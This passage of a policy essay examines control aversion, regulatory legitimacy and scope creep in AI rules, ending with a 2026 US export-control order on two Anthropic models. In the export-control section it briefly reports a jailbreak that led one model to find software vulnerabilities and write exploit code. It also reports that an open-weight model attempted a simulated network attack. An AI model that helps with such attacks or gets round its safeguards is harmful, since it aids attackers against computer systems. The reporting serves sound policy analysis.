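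This supports seeking voluntary compliance before requiring it, and governments could do the same with AI by making a voluntary testing commitment binding once most developers have kept it for a while. But a developer that tested its last model can still skip testing the next one, whereas people who are already vaccinated can't undo it when a mandate arrives.

### Climate rules and the sense of lost freedom

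Emergency measures could be a special case, because people expect them to end. In *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, Schmelz and Bowles (2026) asked a representative sample of 3,306 Germans the same kind of question about five lifestyle changes that lower carbon emissions. These were heating living rooms to no more than 21°C, eating less meat, keeping cars out of city centres, giving up short-haul flights and avoiding carbon-heavy products. Part of the sample also answered the Covid-19 questions again.

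The cost of control here is the average drop in agreement when a measure is enforced instead of voluntary. For example, someone who rates the voluntary version 4 and the enforced version 1 contributes a drop of 3 points to the average. The cost of control was 52% greater for the climate measures than for the Covid-19 ones. Agreement dropped sharply for the heating limit, even compared with the tracing app from the 2020 survey.

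| Response | Tracing app, voluntary (2020) | Tracing app, enforced (2020) | Heating limit, voluntary | Heating limit, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully agree | 36% | 18% | 43% | 15% |
| Agree fully or mostly (rating of 3 or 4) | 51% | 29% | 63% | 25% |
| Do not agree at all | 22% | 41% | 11% | 43% |

For all five climate measures, the best predictor of control aversion was the feeling that the enforced version "restricts my freedom". However, no climate or Covid-19 measure was seen this way by a majority. Giving up short-haul flights, which the fewest people saw as a threat to freedom, also had the fewest control-averse respondents among the climate policies.

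People who believed that a measure worked were generally much less control-averse. Those convinced that masks and travel limits were effective agreed more with these measures when the government enforced them. Schmelz and Bowles warn that causation may run the other way. For example, a keen driver who hates a proposed city-centre car ban may prefer to believe that such bans do nothing for the climate.

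For heating and meat, however, neither belief in the measure, nor trust in institutions, nor concern about climate change seemed to reduce control aversion. Schmelz and Bowles think people react this way when a rule enters their personal space, and that clever policy design may not help much.

The polls in which most Americans favoured rules on AI developers may therefore be poor evidence of how users would react to a rule that affects them directly, such as one that lets someone read their chatbot conversations.

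Mandates can still be worthwhile, as Schmelz and Bowles acknowledge. They point out that smoking restrictions and seat belt requirements worked, and they offer a mathematical model in which a mandate can move a society to greener habits even though it weakens some people's goodwill. They worry about measures that depend on goodwill to work, or on voters to keep them in force. The survey did not test whether control-averse people voted against anyone or got a policy repealed.

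### Fair treatment of people who doubt the law

The German surveys compare compulsion with a recommendation, but not a fair regulator with an unfair one. The most relevant research on regulators' fairness is about tax.

During the 1990s tens of thousands of Australians put money into mass-marketed schemes that promised large tax deductions. In 1998 the Australian Taxation Office began to disallow the deductions and demanded the unpaid tax, with interest and penalties. Many investors felt they had done nothing wrong and refused to pay. Drawing on a survey of 2,292 taxpayers accused of avoidance, Murphy argues in *The role of trust in nurturing compliance* that threats and legal coercion cost more than other methods and sometimes fail to gain compliance, and that authorities need to pay attention to trust.

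The tax office demanded a lot of money in a way the investors resented, so the amount, the treatment or both could explain their anger. People who owe a large sum also have a motive to call the collector untrustworthy. The case shows that coercion can harden resistance among people who aren't habitual lawbreakers, but not how many would have paid if the tax office had asked for the same money more considerately.

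In surveys about taxation, social security and law enforcement, Murphy, Tyler and Curtis (2009), in *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, found that the perceived fairness of the authorities' procedure mattered more for compliance among people who questioned the legitimacy of the law than among those who accepted it. This suggests that polite inspectors and a right of appeal could improve compliance even by a developer who thinks the government had no business passing an AI law at all.

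This suggests that fair treatment can partly make up for a law that people don't believe in, so Schmidt and Wood may be too pessimistic about how far good procedure can compensate for other failings. But the result could also be a ceiling effect. If 95% of people who accept a law already obey it, fairer treatment can raise their compliance by at most 5 percentage points, while if only 60% of doubters obey it, their compliance can rise by up to 40 points, even if fairness matters equally to both groups.

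Murphy (2016), in *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, distinguishes resistant defiance, in which people object to how an authority behaves and want it to behave better, from dismissive defiance, in which they have stopped caring what it thinks. Fair procedure reduced resistant defiance over time but left dismissive defiance unchanged. The effect of fair procedure on self-reported compliance did not differ between defiant people and others.

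The two findings can both be true, because doubting a law is different from defying an authority. Still, the claim that fair procedure also works on doubters is safer than the claim that it works best on them. Resistant defiance is close to pushback, so a regulator that listens has a reasonable chance of calming ordinary opponents of an AI rule. It has much less chance with a company that has already decided to treat the regulator as an obstacle.

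### From individuals to companies

All of this evidence so far comes from individuals. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy* notes that researchers have tried far less often to use fair procedure to explain why companies and their employees obey the law. So there is little evidence on whether companies mostly weigh the material risks of breaking a rule, as Bagley suspects.

Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) point to a large body of interview research in which managers' sense of unfair treatment by regulators undermined their companies' commitment to comply. Such interviews can't rule out that managers who wanted to break a rule used unfairness as an excuse. In hypothetical cases about corporate conduct, perceived fairness and legitimacy mattered only when the company dealt directly with a regulator.

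If that holds for AI, fair treatment would matter most for the few large developers whose staff meet the regulator regularly, although they are also the ones with legal departments. A small business that uses someone else's model may never speak to an official, so its view of the law will depend on the cost and on what it reads.

In the laboratory game, a controlled agent can hold back only what it would otherwise have given freely. This suggests that a regulator loses no goodwill by controlling a company that does only the legal minimum. In the formula, s is close to 1 for such a company, so control leaves the regulator better off. But a developer that does more than the law requires, perhaps by publishing extra test results, could respond to control by stopping the extra work.

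Such a developer might cut back even if nobody there feels insulted. Once a law lists ten required tests, a cautious lawyer may advise publishing only those ten results, because an eleventh could be used against the company in court. The loss to safety is the same as if the company had acted out of resentment. Legal protection for voluntary disclosures might prevent it, but more respectful treatment by the regulator wouldn't.

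The surveys apply more readily to people who use AI systems, though they can't show how many control-averse users would switch to another chatbot.

### How to test an AI rule

None of these studies concerned an AI rule, and none varied both how much a rule covers and how officials adopt it. A survey experiment could vary both by randomly showing each respondent one of four versions of the same AI rule. The figures here are invented and give the share of respondents who would oppose each version.

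| | Legislature passes it after hearings | Official imposes it overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | 20% | 45% |
| Broad rule | 30% | 75% |

In this example, broadening the rule adds 10 points of opposition when a legislature passes it and 30 points when an official imposes it overnight. Using the overnight order instead of the legislature adds 25 points for a narrow rule and 45 for a broad one. Scope and procedure each increase the other's effect. Real results should differ mainly between the columns if the authorisation view is right, and mainly between the rows if the overreach view is right.

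The stated cost to the respondent would have to be the same in all four versions, or people might oppose the broad rule just because they expect to pay more for it. To test the organised-interests view as well, an experimenter could vary that cost separately and ask both managers of AI companies and ordinary users.

Opposing the rule should also cost respondents money, given what happened when Ziegelmeyer and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee. The experimenter could give users a small sum and let them choose between a chatbot that follows the rule and a slightly more expensive one that doesn't, since paying extra to avoid the rule would show that they mind it.

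## How to tell scope creep from a legitimate extension of authority

Such an experiment could show how much people mind a new control, but not whether anyone had the right to impose it. We therefore need tests that don't depend on people's reactions to distinguish scope creep from a legitimate extension of authority. Surveillance scholars have worked on one such test, and courts have several.

### When a new purpose counts as creep

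Writers on databases and surveillance usually call the problem "function creep". In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) noticed that hundreds of publications a year complained of it, though nobody had written a paper on what it is. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

The proper activity is what the system is supposed to do. A change is transformative if it alters the kind of activity and not just the amount, and imperceptible if people don't notice this as it happens. A change that is both is contestable, because the debate it needed never took place. On this definition, it is not function creep when a hospital adds patients to its records system, because only the amount of activity changes. Nor is it function creep if the hospital's board announces that researchers may use the records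 and asks for objections, because everyone can see the purpose change.

Gradual expansion matters because it hides a change in kind, which Koops describes as a change that looks linear but isn't. Suppose an AI regulator keeps a register of serious failures that developers report. In the second year, it asks which user accounts were involved, to avoid counting a failure twice. In the third, it lets the police search those accounts in fraud cases, and in the fourth, for any crime. Each step is small, but together they turn a register for finding faulty models into one for finding suspects.

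Sweden's surveillance laws grew in much this way, as Markus Naarttijärvi recounts in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). A 1973 act allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. In 1988 a parliamentary committee said further exceptions were out of the question. In 2007 the government gave the security service much wider preventive powers, and cited the existing rules for people it could not deport as proof that such powers were not unusual. A 2012 law then let law enforcement agencies obtain records of where people's phones had been without a court's permission.

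New statutes authorised all of this, but a series of votes can produce a change that legislators never considered in any single vote. To notice such a change, they have to compare a proposal with the original power as well as with the most recent one.

A power can also expand when a government weakens its safeguards. After a fierce public backlash in 2008, the Swedish government barred the police from directing a defence agency's interception of internet cables. That limit lasted about five years, until 2013, when the police gained the power on condition that they received no intelligence about matters already under criminal investigation. In 2019 the government replaced that condition with a ban on using the intelligence in investigations. Naarttijärvi thinks technical changes like these attract less public interest than a new power would.

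Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that creep is normal. He argues that companies design face recognition and similar systems so that customers can find new uses for them, and that powerful interests decide which use counts as the proper one. The objection also applies to laws, because an official can fit almost anything under a stated purpose such as "public safety". European data-protection law tries to avoid this by requiring organisations to collect personal data only for specified and explicit purposes, though Kornweitz notes that police and intelligence agencies can often override the rule. He also reports Koops's own remedy, which is to reassess a system regularly and require its operators to argue that any change fits its purpose.

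An agency's work can change while its purpose stays the same, which *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) calls drift. An agency set up to help developers test their models might slowly start spending most of its time penalising them, and a check for new purposes would miss the change.

### What courts ask

Courts first ask whether the authority had the power to act at all. An official who goes beyond the powers granted by law acts *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers", and a court can cancel the decision even if it was sensible.

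The distinction is hard to draw when an agency finds a new use for broad words in an old law. The best-known American example is the Supreme Court case *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). A section of the Clean Air Act let the EPA base emission limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had used the section only a handful of times since 1970, and had always based the limits on ways to make plants run more cleanly. In 2015 it set limits so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them without helping to shift electricity production to gas, wind or solar power. It projected that coal could supply 27% of American electricity by 2030, down from 38% in 2014.

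By six votes to three, the court held that Congress had not given the EPA this power. It relied on the *major questions doctrine*, under which an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), the court had never used that name before. The majority was suspicious because the EPA had found a new power in the vague language of a rarely used section, and because Congress had repeatedly rejected a similar programme. The EPA had also admitted that parts of the electricity system lay outside its traditional expertise.

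Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress writes broad laws so that agencies can respond to new problems. Advanced AI is a very new problem, and a doctrine that counts novelty against an agency makes old laws poorly suited to dealing with it.

U.S. Supreme Court justices still disagree about the major questions doctrine. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine held that a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports does not let him impose tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the doctrine, and they said it applies to emergency laws too. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

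The European Union has three principles for judging whether it is overstepping its authority. Under *conferral*, it can use only the powers that its member states gave it in the treaties. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive banning tobacco advertising, because the EU had adopted it under its power to improve the internal market and much of the ban did nothing to help trade between member states. Under *subsidiarity*, the EU should act only if member states can't achieve the aim adequately on their own. Under *proportionality*, a measure must not go further than its aim requires, so judges ask whether it can work, whether something milder would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive. They rarely overturn EU legislation as disproportionate, because they give legislators wide discretion in complex matters.

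Conferral and the major questions doctrine are about who holds a power. Proportionality is a separate test, because an authority that plainly holds a power can still exert more control than the danger justifies.

### Six questions to put to an extension

The six questions below combine these tests with the research on legitimacy. No court or regulator uses them as a set.

| Question | Mainly concerns | Draws on |
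|---|---|---|
| Does the power's purpose cover the new use? | Law | *Ultra vires*, conferral, function creep |
| Did someone entitled to do so freshly authorise the extension? | Law | The major questions doctrine, Beetham's condition that power follow established rules |
| Is it proportionate to a stated risk? | Justification | The EU's proportionality principle |
| Did the authority give reasons? | Perception | Tyler's work on procedural justice |
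| Can the governed contest it? | Perception | Procedural justice, Abiri's principle of contestation |
| Does it expire or face review? | Justification | Regular reassessment as a remedy for function creep |

The middle column is a simplification. EU judges treat proportionality as law, and many countries legally require regulators to give reasons and allow appeals.

An extension of authority is scope creep only if it both departs from the original purpose and lacks proper authorisation. A control that is out of proportion to the risk is overreach even if a legislature approved it. Giving people reasons for a control and a right to challenge it mostly affects whether they accept it, though it also helps to expose bad controls. An end date or a review guards against keeping controls that are no longer justified.

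What to do depends on which answer is bad, not on how many are good, because five good answers don't give an official a power that the law withholds. If a control is lawful and proportionate, and people resent it only because nobody explained it, the authority should keep it and explain it. If it is useful but unauthorised, the authority should ask the legislature for the power. If it is authorised but excessive, critics may well lose in court and will have to persuade legislators instead. Public approval doesn't change the legal answers, so the register that turned into a police database is still scope creep even if nobody minds.

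### Biden's order on reports from developers

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training very large models. The general threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Companies had to report on the training, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order cited the Defense Production Act of 1950 as its legal authority.

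That act allows the president to secure supplies for national defence and to collect information from companies for that purpose. The government had long used this power to survey defence suppliers. Defenders of the order could say that it did the same for a new technology, since officials can't plan for national defence without knowing who is building models that might help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Critics replied that a law about supplying the military had become a way to supervise civilian products. A survey usually covers suppliers' capacity at one time, whereas companies would have had to keep reporting under the order for as long as they trained large models.

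Whether the act's purpose covered the reports is therefore arguable, but Congress had clearly not given fresh authorisation. It had last extended the information power in 2018 and had passed no law requiring AI developers to report. Even so, a court might not have treated this as a major question, because requiring reports from a few large companies would not have restructured an industry in the way the EPA's plan would have. The order ended before any court ruled on it.

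The order was more defensible on proportionality, since it covered few companies and gave the government no power to block a model. The strongest criticism here is that computing power is a crude measure of danger. The order stated the risks it was meant to address. Companies could comment on the detailed rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, but this consultation came late, because the White House had announced that January that it was already compelling reports. The order had no end date, though the power behind it was due to lapse in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

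President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the Commerce Department never completed its rule. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order as a threat to innovation, so resistance played some part. But Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders the same day, many of them unrelated to AI.

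The missing authorisation probably shortened the order's life simply by making it easier to revoke. A president can cancel an earlier president's order alone, while repealing a statute takes a majority in both chambers of Congress. Trump could have revoked the order just as easily if every developer had been happy with it.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The EU added general-purpose models to its AI Act while the Act was still a proposal. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their use, so software for choosing job applicants faced strict duties and a spam filter faced almost none. A model that can write a poem, filter spam and rank applicants didn't fit this scheme.

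National governments in the Council of the EU agreed in December 2022 that the AI Act should cover general-purpose AI, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament proposed more detailed duties in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models themselves, but negotiators kept binding duties in the deal they reached in December. Under the final Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document how the model works. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the Act presumes that it carries "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

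Supporters of the addition argue that a flaw in a model passes into every product built on it, and that the companies building those products often can't correct it. Laufer and colleagues' game partly supports them, because it shows that a weak rule binding only the companies that build on a model could lower safety. Critics say that the Act was supposed to regulate uses, and that these duties apply whatever a model is for. They also point out that the Commission wrote its impact assessment for a draft that didn't include the duties.

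The EU's rules on general-purpose models were not scope creep, though the critics may be right about the policy. Nobody had an existing power over these models to expand. The elected Parliament and the member states' governments openly created a new one, and had more than a year to debate it. The EU's treaty power over the internal market very likely covers the rules, since companies sell the same model in every member state. For the same reason, 27 national rulebooks would be a poor substitute.

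Proportionality is more open to dispute. The Act reserves its heaviest duties for the largest models, which is in its favour, but like Biden's order, it uses computing power as a sign of danger. The Act's preamble gives reasons for the duties, though a fresh impact assessment would have given better ones. A company whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and can challenge a fine in court. The Commission must review the Act periodically.

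The Commission can also adjust the threshold without a new act of Parliament. Raising it as computers get faster would be a routine update, but lowering it to cover thousands of small models would stretch the meaning of "systemic risk" far enough to raise the question of scope creep for the first time.

### Chatbot bills that reach ordinary users

The chatbot bills burden people other than those they are meant to protect. Legislators wrote the bills after parents sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their children. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) describes one complaint in which a family alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of a 16-year-old's messages for self-harm content but never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

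The federal GUARD Act would ban under-18s from "AI companions", which it defines as chatbots designed to simulate friendship, therapeutic conversation, or other interpersonal or emotional interaction. To keep children out, companies would have to check adults' ages too. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* says the bill would require an account and an age check for everyone who uses any AI chatbot. But Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that an amendment limited the checks to companion chatbots before the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April. The two articles also differ on whether chatbots must remind users every 30 minutes that they aren't human, so Biometric Update may be describing the text before the amendment.

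Florida's SB 482, which Governor Ron DeSantis promoted as an "AI Bill of Rights", took a milder approach to the same problem. FSU College of Law's *AI Governance* explains that the bill would have required companies to get a parent's consent before a minor used a companion chatbot, and to tell users when they were dealing with AI. A company has to know which users are minors before it can ask for a parent's consent, so this bill could also have led to age checks on adults.

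Sponsors of the GUARD Act say companies have had their chance. In The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*, Senator Josh Hawley calls "bright-line rules" a moral duty, and Senator Richard Blumenthal says technology companies can't be trusted to follow their consciences. The amended bill lets companies use age information that a bank or an app store already holds, which would spare some adults from showing identification again.

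Civil liberties groups consider the bill's wording too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that the amended bill is narrower but says important definitions are still unclear. A general-purpose assistant that responds kindly to someone's account of a bad day might or might not count as simulating emotional interaction. A company facing penalties could decide to check every user's age.

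Neither bill would be scope creep, because a new statute has its own stated purpose and authorisation. The main issue is whether checking every user's age is proportionate. If, hypothetically, one in 20 users of a companion chatbot were under 18, the company would check 19 adults for every child it found. That may be reasonable for a product that imitates a romantic partner, but it is much less reasonable for an assistant that people mostly use for spreadsheets, which is why the committee's amendment matters so much.

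There is disagreement over whether milder measures would protect children as well. Ambrose (2026) argues against age verification and blanket bans in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. A rival Senate proposal, the CHATBOT Act, relies on parental controls and consent. But parental controls also fail when a child claims to be an adult, so they don't entirely remove the need to know who is a child.

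The sponsors of both bills gave their reasons in public, with bereaved parents present. It is less clear how a user could contest a decision. Companies can defend themselves in court, but the age check will probably mistake some adults for children, and those adults need a quick way to correct the error. Neither bill was temporary, which is a weakness when the products and the methods of checking age are changing so fast.

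Neither bill has become law. The Florida Senate passed SB 482 by 35 votes to 2 on 4 March 2026, but the bill died in the House nine days later (Florida Senate official history, 2026). The Senate passed a refiled version by 37 to 1 on 28 April (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026), and it failed in the House the next day (BillSponsor, *Florida Senate Bill 2*, 2026).

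The bill's breadth seems to have had little to do with its stalling in the Florida House. Russon (2026) reports in *Senate passes AI Bill of Rights as lawmakers debate parental opt-out* that House Speaker Daniel Perez, like President Trump, wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI. News From The States also mentions bad relations between the two chambers. The bill's sponsor, Tom Leek, had little patience with the case for federal leadership, saying, "If your plan is to wait for Congress, God help you," according to Local 10's *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House* (2026).

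By late May, the full Senate had still not voted on the GUARD Act. In August, a Senate committee approved four proposals to protect children online, including from chatbots. These will probably clash with a package that the House had already passed and several senators consider "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### Why almost any rule looks overbroad to someone

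Critics kept calling the GUARD Act too broad after its sponsors narrowed it. They could do so honestly, because nearly every rule is too broad. A rule written in general terms covers some harmless cases, and narrowing the wording usually exempts some harmful ones.

Say that there are 1,000 chatbots and that 100 of them endanger children. A broad definition covers all 1,000, so it burdens 900 harmless products. A narrow one covers 120, of which 70 are dangerous, so it burdens only 50 harmless products but misses 30 dangerous ones. If burdening a harmless chatbot costs 1 unit and missing a dangerous one costs c units, then

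cost of the broad definition = 900

cost of the narrow definition = 50 + 30c

The broad definition is better whenever c is more than about 28. These numbers are made up, but both definitions are "overbroad" in the everyday sense, so the word doesn't help anyone choose between them.

American courts use the term "overbroad" more strictly in free-speech cases. They strike down a law for overbreadth only if it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it can properly restrict. A critic who calls a chatbot bill overbroad in this sense has to show roughly how many lawful conversations it would prevent, and can't rely on one absurd example.

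The charge of scope creep is also convenient, because a trade association that doesn't want to argue with grieving parents can oppose a child-safety bill by objecting to a definition in it rather than to its aim. The objection can still be valid. The Software and Information Industry Association, which urged the committee to reject the GUARD Act, warned about the large-scale collection of identity documents. Newsmax reports that Senator Alex Padilla had similar worries about data security, but he voted for the bill.

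Asking critics for wording they would accept can reveal what they object to. Ambrose offers alternatives, so legislators can compare her safeguards with an age check. A critic who rejects every draft, however narrow, probably opposes the rule itself. Critics can also object that the same rule is both too narrow and too broad. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and also that it applied strict standards to their most basic functions.

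## The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models with a private letter to one company, and nobody outside the government could comment on it first. Critics of SB 1047 and the GUARD Act had been able to argue about the wording of those bills because legislators had published it.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block risky requests. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

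Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared that attackers, including military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia, could do the same. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another reported motive, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report has a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

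Officials say that before issuing the order, they checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received the letter, which required a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

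### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, both inside the United States and abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet connection shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality.

Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that the restriction could apply to any internal tool or automated agent that passed a foreign employee's request to the models. Anthropic therefore turned both models off for everyone that day. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

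### What Anthropic disputed and what it agreed to

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It called the jailbreak narrow and said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It argued that if regulators withdrew models for flaws like this, no developer could release a new one.

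Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. It says several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a financial interest in the results, because the claim it was testing was costing it money. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the jailbreak as far more serious than Anthropic did and accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety.

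The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos. The exemption covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on the list. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

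Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could bring the restrictions back if the company failed to do so or if circumstances changed.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company promised to give officials early access to test future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power to help them.

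### The request about GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 in late June when the government asked it, without issuing an order, to start with a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch. It said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit (2026).

In a post quoted by CNA, Altman wrote that the government's extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". A test concerns the model, and a company can prepare for it. Choosing customers lets officials decide which businesses get a valuable tool first, and they may exclude businesses that have done nothing wrong.

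President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June creating a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Formally, OpenAI could have refused the request about GPT-5.6. But the government had just restricted Anthropic's models after Amodei declined to withdraw one, so refusing would have looked risky.

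### Objections and a short lawsuit

People with very different politics criticised the order. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that all software has vulnerabilities and asked whether the government could now switch off an AI company's products whenever someone found one. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble and McSherry (2026) called the administration's approach "haphazard at best" in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*. Chris McGuire, the guest on *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), complained that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let the chips used to make such models go to China. Some suspected retaliation because the Pentagon was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic.

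*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report in which executives at leading AI companies called the Trump administration's ad hoc approach more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Many in the industry had donated to Trump because they expected him to leave AI alone, but some now wanted a formal framework.

One customer, Legion, sued the US government over the order. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. On 23 June, it told a federal court that losing Fable had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reports that Legion dropped the case within days of the order's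 reversal, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

Nearly all of the resistance to the order was pushback, since critics used public statements, negotiation and a lawsuit. Like backlash, it was abrupt and widely noticed, but few critics denied that the government should have some power over dangerous models.

### Is using a model an export?

The government did not publish the order, but Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters take effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally requires.

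The letter cited a regulation about military and intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order applied to foreigners from every country, and the letter did not say which military or intelligence uses the models made possible.

The larger legal question is whether someone who gets an answer from a model has received an export. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the department has previously said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release. A Fable user never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

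Officials could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers, so access can give away the technology. The essay in the Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can also sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner as an export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis plausible, at least on its face. The models' answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to American technology, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover such access.

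In his view, the law applies most clearly to the weights. But controlling only the weights would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would have barred some of Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people needed to fix the safeguards, from accessing the weights.

### Allies and the threat of exit

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Some European lawmakers described the American power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and called for the EU to secure its own AI.

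Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and has kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington, and Russia and China invested in theirs. Replacing a supplier on that scale takes many years, so if the order pushes allies away from American AI, little of the effect would be visible in 2026.

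A customer can leave faster by using an open-weight model, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July test of one Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, by British and American government institutes. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. An order meant to prevent cyberattacks could weaken protection against them if it drives customers to models like this.

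So far, the loss of customers is mostly a prediction. The Center for European Policy Analysis says European and Asian customers are now looking to less erratic suppliers, but it gives no figures for how many have left.

### What users did when Fable disappeared

The best measurement of switching comes from software developers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied 297 developers who had used Fable in the three days before the order. Anthropic's coding tool can record which model helped with a pull request (a proposed change to a program), so Hua could see what the developers used next.

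While Fable was available, 82.3% of their pull requests named it. During the suspension that share fell to 0.9%, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. So most of the recorded work moved to another Anthropic model. The study would miss some work that moved to other companies' models, because its model-use figures include only pull requests that credit Claude.

From 2 to 15 July, after Fable's return, only 26.9% of their pull requests named it. Lost trust may be one reason, but there are other possible explanations. Hua chose developers who had tried Fable in its first three days, when curiosity was probably highest. The new classifier also interrupted coding more often, and after 7 July most subscribers could use Fable only by paying with usage credits.

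The developers' output hardly changed. The share of their pull requests that were merged (accepted into a project) within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The measure isn't very sensitive, since more than 90% were merged anyway and developers nearly always approved their own. Still, the result suggests that Legion's "existential" harm was not typical of coders who could fall back on Opus 4.8.

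### The government's best defence

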